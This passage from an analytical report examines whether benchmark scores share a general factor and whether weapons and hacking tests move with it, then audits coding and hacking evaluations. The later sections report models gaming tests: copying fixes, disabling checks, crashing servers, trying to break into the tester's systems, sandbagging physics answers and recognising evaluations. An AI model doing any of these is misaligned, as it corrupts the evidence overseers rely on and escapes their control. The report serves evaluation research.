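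Krakauer also removes the first component from a five-benchmark table. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had obscured. Most of this negative correlation results from the calculation itself. When benchmarks have equal weights, removing the first component amounts to subtracting each model's average score, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −1/4, close to Krakauer's figure. The correlations that stay clearly positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and grade-school arithmetic with coding (0.53). These may well reflect narrower skills beneath the general factor, although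 the sample is only 19 models.

### Old models in the same table as new ones

A large first component can also appear when skills are unrelated. Suppose that in the table of invented models, A to D came out in 2023 and E to H in 2026. Among the 2023 models, chemistry and coding have zero correlation, since one of the two models that are better at chemistry is also better at coding and the other is worse. The same is true of the 2026 models. The covariance across all eight models is the average covariance within each year, which is 0, plus the covariance between the yearly averages, which is 25 × 25 = 625. Dividing by the variance of 650 gives the correlation of 0.96, which comes entirely from the gap between the two years.

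So a first component can explain 98% of the variance in scores even when the two skills being measured are unrelated. If the table had contained only one year's models, the share would have been 50%, the minimum for two benchmarks.

Real score tables have some of this problem. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Epoch AI warns that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. To see how much release dates matter, Krakauer fitted a straight line over time to the scores on each of five benchmarks and analysed how far models lay above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, though all ten correlations stayed positive. Release date accounts for part of the general factor, but apparently not the larger part. This test is better evidence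 for a general factor than most of the bigger studies, which did not remove the time trend, though it too has only 19 models.

The correlation across years is real. Models from 2026 are better at both chemistry and coding than models from 2023, and anyone who only wants to know that can rely on the correlation. Relying on it becomes risky when a forecaster extrapolates a general score to predict when models will gain a dangerous skill. In the invented example, getting better at chemistry does not make a model better at coding. If developers stopped training for chemistry, only coding scores would keep rising, and a forecast of chemistry ability based on them would be wrong from then on.

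### Size and shared training data

Models released in the same month still differ greatly in size, and larger ones tend to score higher on every test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Kearns (2025), examined 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles. The average correlation between the sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model). The first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%.

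Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory, a stand-in for model size, but the thesis doesn't quite establish this. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained. When Kearns transformed the scores to allow for their S-shaped relationship with ability and also included size in the analysis, the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14%. But transforming the scores without including size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation seems to have split the factor, and size contributed little. Kearns's method also predicted results on puzzle sets not used to fit it with less error than a method based on principal components, but the difference was well within chance.

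Size could be a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation to it. If larger networks are better at most things, a factor that tracks size measures something real. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models built with the same recipe, the first component rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from a given amount of compute, so neither size nor compute can fully replace the factor. Ilić and Gignac likewise found a correlation of only 0.54 between parameter count and general ability, with most of the gains coming below about 10 billion parameters.

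Another possible explanation is that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which Krakauer points out could alone make scores correlate. The argument goes back to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who showed in 1916 that tests can have a general factor without any general ability behind it. A model's competence might consist of many thousands of small, unrelated facts and tricks, each learned independently of the others. If each benchmark draws on a random 68% of them, any two benchmarks have 68% of their ingredients in common and correlate at 0.68, and ten such benchmarks produce the same 71% first component as before.

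Thomson's account and a single underlying ability predict the same correlations, so we cannot tell them apart from a score table. But a single ability should also improve skills outside the table, whereas overlapping ingredients would improve a new skill only to the extent that it uses them. Giving written advice on growing a virus probably uses many of the same ingredients as a biology exam. Recognising by eye that a culture has gone wrong probably uses fewer, particularly if experts have never written down how they do it.

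### One ability, or every skill at once

Epoch AI frames the disagreement as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, skills are separate and each needs its own work. Scores still rise together there because customers want models that do many things and developers pay for all of them at once, so both worlds produce roughly the same score table.

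Epoch finds a little evidence for the contingent world in its second component. Models score high on this component if they are good at using computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and long tasks, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, the component was only borderline significant. Epoch gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries, because this spending would make little sense if general training improved everything. This evidence isn't decisive either, since specialised training may also have wide benefits.

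In the deep world, unlike in the other, a test that no developer has trained for should correlate with all the others. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to checking this when they adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people: visual pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Over ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as expected in the deep world. The picture version of the pattern puzzles alone correlated at 0.09, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the low figure is weak evidence at most. Epoch also notes that outsiders can't be sure any test is new to a model, because they don't know what it saw in training.

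Evidence from more complex tasks is similarly mixed. Ruan and colleagues used simple benchmarks and the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. The prediction was accurate, which suggests that easy tests can help predict complicated skills. But it relied mostly on programming ability, so a single general score might have been less accurate.

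In a deep world, any sufficiently capable model would be good at virology and hacking whether or not its developer wanted that, so high scores on ordinary benchmarks would be a warning of danger. In a contingent world, a model would gain a dangerous skill when somebody trained it for that skill or a closely related one. Hacking is closely related to coding, which developers spend heavily on, while few customers need help growing pathogens. A general score could then understate models' ability to hack and overstate their ability to build a biological weapon. The real world is probably somewhere in between. The 77% that remains after controlling for release dates is hard to explain without a broad common cause, such as scale, but the Claude models show that developers can still skew a model's profile in one direction.

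### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most widely used summary of general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which presented a method developed to track progress over many years even though most benchmarks saturate within a few. Models from different years have often taken no tests in common, but if one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, B links the two models.

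The method gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

An S-shaped curve relates a model's score on a benchmark to the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model two units above it scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch AI used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores for around 200 models and 40 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a capability value.

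At the index's launch, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. The news site Aigazine reports that the index accounts for 92% of the variation in METR's results. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index with additional internal tests. In the blog post *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician read those values off the company's chart and found that they accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

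An index can account for most of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale and still make large errors. Suppose the horizons in a sample have a standard deviation of three doublings. If an index accounts for 92% of the variation, its typical error is still 0.85 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.8. According to Aigazine, Epoch used the index to predict a horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's own figure was 293 minutes (about 4.9 hours), almost twice as long. An error this large hardly matters in a chart of six years of progress, but it matters to a developer deciding whether a particular model has crossed a capability threshold.

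Much of the agreement may also arise because both measures rise over time, since any two measures that rise steadily will correlate over several years. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, suggests a more specific problem. The index and the time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, but this may partly reflect changes in the tests and so may not be independent confirmation that AI progress accelerated. Many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and step-by-step reasoning appeared that year, covering the skills that new "reasoning" models were built for. These benchmarks separate models more sharply than the older ones, so the same improvement in ability could produce a bigger rise in the index. The time horizon may have a similar problem, because METR's shortest tasks come from one collection and most of the rest from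 another, and models were moving from the first to the second at about the same time. The essay acknowledges that this evidence is far from conclusive.

Its more basic objection is that the units depend on an assumed curve. Epoch describes its scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But the spacing comes from assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, stretched or shifted. A different curve could fit the scores equally well and space the models differently, though their order would hardly change. The choice of tests also affects the values slightly. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that the values of earlier models shifted a little when Anthropic went from 25 tests to 11 for the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank models whose scores are well apart, but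 no point on it corresponds to a known amount of help with an attack.

Hours of human work are easier to picture than index points, so converting an index value into a time horizon can make it more meaningful, but only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* notes that when METR tried its method on video-understanding tasks, human time poorly predicted whether models succeeded. For tasks like those, converting an index value into hours does not make it more meaningful.

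### Several axes instead of one

A single number cannot show that a model is better at some tasks than others. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking. In its example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. The hacking index also uses specialist benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so a model can have a hacking score without a general one.

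The ADeLe Team proposes defining abilities in advance instead of extracting them from score tables. The 2026 version of its testing method, also called ADeLe, defines 18 abilities, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. The researchers label every question on 18 written scales, one for each ability, according to how much of that ability the question demands. They then build a profile of a model from the levels of demand at which it begins to fail, and use it to predict which questions the model will get right on tasks that weren't used to build the profile.

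For 15 models, all released by early 2025, these predictions were moderately good. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. This helps predict where a model will fail, which a general index can't do. The choice of 18 abilities is still a human judgement, and the method would miss a dangerous skill that depends on any other ability.

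The team's objection to factor analysis also matters for judging danger, because the technique can detect a skill only if models differ in it. A skill that every model in the table has, or that every model lacks, adds nothing to the variance, so no factor will represent it. The factor structure can change with each new generation of models, which is one reason studies from different years disagree about the number of factors. Suppose that no current model could guide a novice through rescuing a failed cell culture. A table of their scores, even one that included a test of exactly this, could still show a single strong general factor, but it would not show how much higher a model would have to score on that factor to succeed.

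## Whether tests of weapons and hacking skill move with general ability

The general factor in ordinary benchmark scores matters for safety only if dangerous skills rise with it. This is easiest to check with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because researchers have run it on many models. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, covering knowledge that could help someone misuse a pathogen or break into a computer. There are far fewer results from tests in which a model has to hack something or design an experiment.

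### Hazardous knowledge

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of AI safety really measured general ability. They gave 26 chat models a capabilities score, which was the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, including exams, arithmetic problems and common-sense puzzles, and accounted for 71% of the variance. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark.

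WMDP's correlation with the capabilities score was −0.89. The sign is negative because Ren and colleagues inverted WMDP's accuracy so that a higher score would mean a safer model, as on their other tests. Models with more general ability therefore answered more of the questions about hazardous material correctly. Ignoring the sign, the correlations were 0.88 for the biology questions, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for security. The 12 benchmarks that made up the capabilities score correlated with it at between 0.6 and 0.9, so WMDP followed general ability about as closely as the tests used to define it.

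The research institute Ai2 found almost the same thing in a larger sample. Its *BenchMIRT* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the answers of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. This produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 interpreted as general reasoning and safety. WMDP, whose scoring Ai2 also inverts, correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning, a stronger relationship than the 0.81 for GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. This is not a fully independent check, since WMDP was one of the 16 benchmarks that shaped the general reasoning dimension. All the models also date from March 2025 or earlier, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

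Some of the agreement may come from the question format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks correlated more strongly with others that used the same format than with others that tested the same ability. WMDP is multiple-choice, and so were most of the 12 benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' capabilities score.

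The correlation also depends on the range of models tested. Ren and colleagues' sample ran from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, whereas a decision about a danger threshold usually concerns a few leading models that are much closer together. If general ability varied only a third as much among those models as in the whole sample, and the scatter around the trend stayed the same, a correlation of 0.89 would fall to 0.55.

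Developers can also deliberately weaken the correlation between general ability and WMDP scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a method for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, which lowered performance on WMDP while largely preserving general ability. So a highly capable model won't necessarily do well on WMDP. The correlation is high in these samples presumably because most developers had not tried to weaken it.

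### From knowing to hacking

Ren and colleagues also used CyberSecEval 2, a collection of security tests. Most of these measure whether a model behaves safely, for example by refusing to help with an attack, and so reveal little about its skill. But one part tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Its correlation with the capabilities score was −0.50 for chat models and −0.38 for base models, which have had no chat training. Ren and colleagues do not make clear whether they inverted this score as they did for WMDP, so more capable models may have been better or worse at exploiting flaws. Either way, the correlation is much weaker than for WMDP.

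Scores on tests of behaviour do not follow a single dimension either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 models on eight benchmarks of refusal and truthfulness. One factor explained only 47% of the variance among the models and fitted the data poorly. A weak correlation between a security benchmark and general ability may therefore mean only that the benchmark measures willingness rather than skill.

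A few tests compare knowledge and practice directly. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta gave four open-weight models the WMDP security questions and then two sets of hands-on hacking exercises. The first set was 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking puzzles with known solutions. The second was 10 practice machines that a model had to break into step by step.

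| Model | WMDP security questions correct | Capture-the-flag tasks solved (of 40) | Steps completed on practice machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 54% |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 41% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 42% |

The most knowledgeable model solved the fewest puzzles, and the least knowledgeable solved the most. But the two more knowledgeable models did better on the practice machines. One possible reason is that the testers told the models which steps to take and supplied the result of any step a model failed. This made planning and recovering from mistakes much less important.

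This is very little evidence. The gap between 7 and 11 puzzles out of 40 could easily be due to chance, and gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting the task, which may have lowered its score. Correlations from a handful of models are also unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, the correlation between two such measures was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18. Meta's results are a reason to test hacking directly, but they do not show that knowledge and hacking skill are unrelated.

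### Which questions still separate models

Averages can also hide where a model has improved. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, analyses each question separately. It uses the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but gives a difficulty and a slope to each question instead of each benchmark. The slope is called the question's discrimination, because a steeper curve separates stronger models from weaker ones more sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark they examined, so some questions are far more useful than others for telling models apart.

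The information a question gives about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. For equally discriminating questions, this is largest when P is 50% and falls to about a twenty-fifth of that when P is 99%. Questions that are far too hard for the model are just as uninformative. None of Meta's four models took full control of any of the 10 practice machines, so that result can't show which of them is the best hacker.

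*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the method to tests of biology that could serve medicine or weapons. It found that many of the tasks no longer provide useful information. The rest still separate models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real-world risks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly found that publicly described biorisk benchmarks had all saturated rapidly, including those designed to measure practical laboratory skill.

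Suppose a test has 100 questions and every recent model answers the easiest 80 correctly. If one model gets 5 of the other 20 right and its successor gets 15, the score rises only from 85 to 95, even though correct answers on the questions that still separate the models have tripled. A flattening score is therefore poor evidence that dangerous knowledge has stopped growing. However, item response theory can show only that the hard questions are difficult for models, and they might not correspond to anything that holds attackers back.

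### Growth in hacking and software skill

If hacking skill depends on the same general ability as other work, it should improve at a similar pace. Several groups have checked this by applying METR's time-horizon method to hacking tasks. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an estimate from June 2025 based on five benchmarks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, involved ten security professionals in its study, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published two estimates of its own in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, along with a comparable one it calculated from METR's software results.

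| Estimate | Skill | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Hacking | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR's results, analysed by AISI | Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

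AISI's estimate of how long hacking horizons take to double fell from 8 months to 4.7 over one winter. Going from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks requires 5.3 doublings, which would take 43 months at the earlier rate and 25 at the later one. Part of the change probably comes from the period covered. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gives 8 months as an upper bound, traces horizons back to early 2023, before reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Lyptus's figures also show slower growth over the longer period.

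Hacking and software skill seem to have grown at about the same rate since late 2024. Leaving out any one model changes AISI's hacking estimate from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0, a range that includes the software estimate of 4.2.

Two models released in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better at hacking than the trend predicted. AISI can't tell whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks have become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. This may mean the model improved more at hacking than at software, but a single model has little effect on a fitted trend.

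Similar growth rates do not show that one general ability drives both hacking and coding, since the two are so closely related that they could rise together anyway. Two estimates can also agree on growth but differ on the level. In mid-2025, Peters put the best models' hacking horizon at 6 minutes, while AISI put it at over an hour. Both used a 50% success rate, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks, the time estimates and the way each ran its tests.

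Even two hacking tests from the same organisation can give different estimates of how far a model is behind the leading ones. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but only the older Opus 4.5 on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2 was therefore four months behind the leading models on the short tasks and seven months behind on the longer attacks.

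### What an indirect correlation can prove

Researchers often know how a test relates to general ability, and may have a rough idea of how a dangerous skill relates to it. It is tempting to conclude that the test must follow the skill, but this is often wrong. If the test's correlation with general ability is a and the skill's is b, the correlation between the test and the skill can be anywhere in the range

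ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

We can picture general ability, a test score and a skill as arrows, where the correlation between any two is the cosine of the angle between them. A test that correlates at 0.9 with general ability is 26 degrees away from it, and a skill that correlates at 0.5 is 60 degrees away. If the test and the skill are on the same side of general ability, they are 34 degrees apart and correlate at 0.83. If they are on opposite sides, they are 86 degrees apart and correlate at 0.07.

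| Skill's correlation with general ability | Possible correlation between the skill and a test at 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.15 to 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 to 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.32 to 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 to 1.00 |

If a skill's correlation with general ability is 0.5, the higher-scoring of two models would also be the more skilled one between 52% and 81% of the time, assuming test scores and skill follow a joint normal distribution. A test at the bottom of that range would be almost useless for choosing which model to examine more closely.

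If the test and the skill have nothing in common except general ability, their correlation is a × b, or 0.45. It is higher only if the test also measures something specific to the skill, such as the ability to work out why a cell culture died. It is lower if models that do better on the test than their general ability predicts tend to be worse at the skill than it predicts. This could happen if some developers concentrate on exam questions and others on training models to carry out tasks. These bounds hold only when all three correlations come from the same models, but the correlations usually come from different studies.

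### Why hands-on skill may not follow

Models learn most facts about pathogens and software flaws from the same books, papers and websites as everything else. A larger model trained on more text learns more of both, so hazardous knowledge rises with general knowledge. Besides knowledge, carrying out a task requires choosing the next step without being given a question, and noticing when something has gone wrong.

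According to AISI's trends report, leading models in 2025 scored up to 60% above the expert baseline on open-ended biology questions but struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) from start to finish. For example, they put the sequences together in the wrong order. In 2026, RAND tested whether seven AI agents could choose the right computational tool for a biological task. According to *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026), a science digest, many were right around 80% of the time when asked which tool performed a given function, but all of them did worse when the same question came up within a realistic piece of work.

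Some practical skills seem to behave like knowledge. In *ABC-Bench*, the best models got perfect scores on designing DNA fragments for assembly and on programming a laboratory robot, both of which have well-documented methods. They were weakest at disguising DNA from screening, for which nobody has published a procedure. The researchers also had one model write instructions for a real robot, which assembled DNA in all three experiments after a person passed the error messages back to the model, a better result than in the simulation. Performance may therefore depend largely on whether somebody has written the method down and whether the model gets clear feedback when it fails.

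Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Lack of knowledge therefore accounted for some of the novices' difficulty, and general progress should reduce that part. The rest may come from a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only through practice, since novices at the bench have neither a robot's precision nor error messages to guide them. How much difficulty would remain is uncertain. Laboratory trials with people are too slow and expensive to repeat for a hundred models, so there is no figure for hands-on help equivalent to the 0.89 that researchers found for WMDP.

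## Audits of tests: why a score can be too high or too low

A correlation between two benchmarks doesn't show whether either set of scores is accurate. Auditors check this by examining individual runs to see how a model got its score and whether the tasks it failed were fair. Most audits concern coding tests, because a coding agent leaves a full log of its commands and a programmer can judge the result. Coding is also closely related to two dangers that developers worry about, hacking and automated AI research. OpenAI tracks progress in coding under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the company's capability thresholds.

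### Answers in the training data

The best-known coding benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the unfixed code. It passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests that programmers wrote for the original fix.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in training data, in every model the company examined. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a problem's ID alone.

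Many of the hidden tests were also faulty. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as the name of a function, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. A perfect programmer who failed all 82 problems would score about 84%, not far above the best model's 80.9%.

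Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, sometimes on the same problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems add 6.2 percentage points to a score, about as much as the best score on the benchmark had gained in six months. A gain of that size is therefore no longer good evidence of better programming, though this doesn't prove that the whole gain came from memory.

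OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination added to each model's score. It also stood to gain from discrediting a benchmark that Anthropic's models had led for most of the benchmark's history, although it found contamination in its own models too.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark, then withdrew the recommendation in July. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents working under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249. If the 30% figure is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed unstated requirements or reproduced answers it saw in training, though OpenAI found such contamination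 rarer and milder than in the older benchmark. It may also have passed some tasks with incomplete fixes because the tests check too little.

### Shortcuts in the logs

SWE-Bench Pro also had a simpler leak, because the software environment in which models worked contained each project's full change history, including the correct fix. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that the company Datacurve reviewed the logs and found Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looking up the fix in more than 12% of runs. Most other models did not do this. A copied fix passes the same tests as an original one, so the copying cannot be detected from the score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because of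 such copying.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search past test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Models had found walkthroughs of hacking puzzles online, disabled the checks in coding tests, and crashed servers instead of exploiting the intended flaw. They succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and in at least 4.8% of runs on an internal test of exploiting specific software flaws. Nearly all the cheating on the internal test would have been avoided if the marking had not accepted a crashed server as a success.

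The UK's AI Security Institute found much higher rates, partly because it counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models tried to cheat in the institute's hacking tests, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute explains in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that its staff read the logs before publishing any score, and that to its knowledge no successful cheating remains in its results. Asking the models can't replace reading the logs, because they described their forbidden actions as wrong less than half the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning for 87% of its forbidden actions.

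Some shortcuts matter more than others for judging danger. Walkthroughs exist only for published puzzles, so looking one up is no evidence that a model can break into a new target. Attacking the computers that run the test, however, takes hacking skill. In one AISI test that a configuration mistake had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems. The institute thinks this could have worked against weaker security. The run counts as a failure, but its log is more worrying than those of many successful runs.

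### Passing the tests and writing usable code

A model can also pass a test without cheating and still produce code that isn't ready to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which METR had also used in a trial with human developers. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged none usable as it stood.

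Four of the 15 submissions had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not properly do what the task required. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time the original task took.

METR's staff do not decide what goes into those projects, and their checklist was strict. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both points. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

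The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had once accepted, and approved only 68%. METR treats this as the best achievable result and divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that 34% becomes 50%. Approval rates were on average 35 points lower than the automatic scores before this adjustment and 24 points lower after it. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the automatic tests.

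METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of better work. They had one attempt each, while a human developer gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems.

How much the gap matters depends on the danger. Untidy code causes problems in a project that people must maintain for years, so it is relevant to how much AI research a model could take over. An attacker may need a program to work only once, so for hacking, the rejections that matter are those of fixes that did not solve the problem or that broke something else. Subtracting the full 24 points would overcorrect in that case.

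### Setups that hold a model back

Scores can also be too low, often because testers gave the model too few resources. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text, often short words) on each of its short hacking tasks. It allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks and thinks performance would keep improving beyond that. AISI keeps the 2.5 million limit so that it can compare models over time. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

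A fixed token limit lowers scores most on long tasks, which also most resemble a real attack. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI found that no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. On software tasks, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens increased success rates by about 25%.

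A larger token budget does not always raise a model's score. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model's results on Cybench barely improved with many more tokens, which suggests that the model could not solve the remaining tasks. Testers therefore can't correct for a small budget by adding a standard number of points, and have to rerun the test with a larger one.

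Poor tools and faulty marking also lower scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from published audits. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce raised performance on a hacking test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% on one of the task collections it uses to estimate time horizons.

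Kirgis and colleagues also audited τ-Bench Airline, in which a model acts as an airline's customer service agent. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In some, the answer key required a cancellation that the airline's written policy forbade. A model's score is the share of tasks it completes on all five attempts. Across 13 models, the average score was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks, which implies that the models scored under 2% on the faulty half.

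That comparison makes the models look slightly better than they are. The auditors first looked for tasks that almost every model failed, and removing such tasks raises the average score whether or not they are faulty. A separate audit by researchers at Amazon, which Kirgis and colleagues discovered only afterwards, is more convincing. The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks.

Refusals are a particular problem in tests of dangerous skills because they are usually marked as failures. Wynne and Ududec (2025), in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, read AISI's logs and found refusals among the faults in its test runs. Some models refused outright, while others stopped working on the task without explanation. An attacker may find a way around a refusal, so the score should reflect what the model could do if it didn't refuse. This is presumably why METR (2026) received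 a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one for its evaluation.

Even a well-run test measures only one version of a model. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a copy saved later in training. It did better and became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. A developer that tests an early checkpoint may therefore release a more capable model than the one it tested.

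Models may also recognise that they are being tested or do badly on purpose. METR observed substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty. The documented cases of deliberate underperformance are isolated, whereas AISI found that every model it checked attempted forbidden shortcuts.

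### When models get full marks

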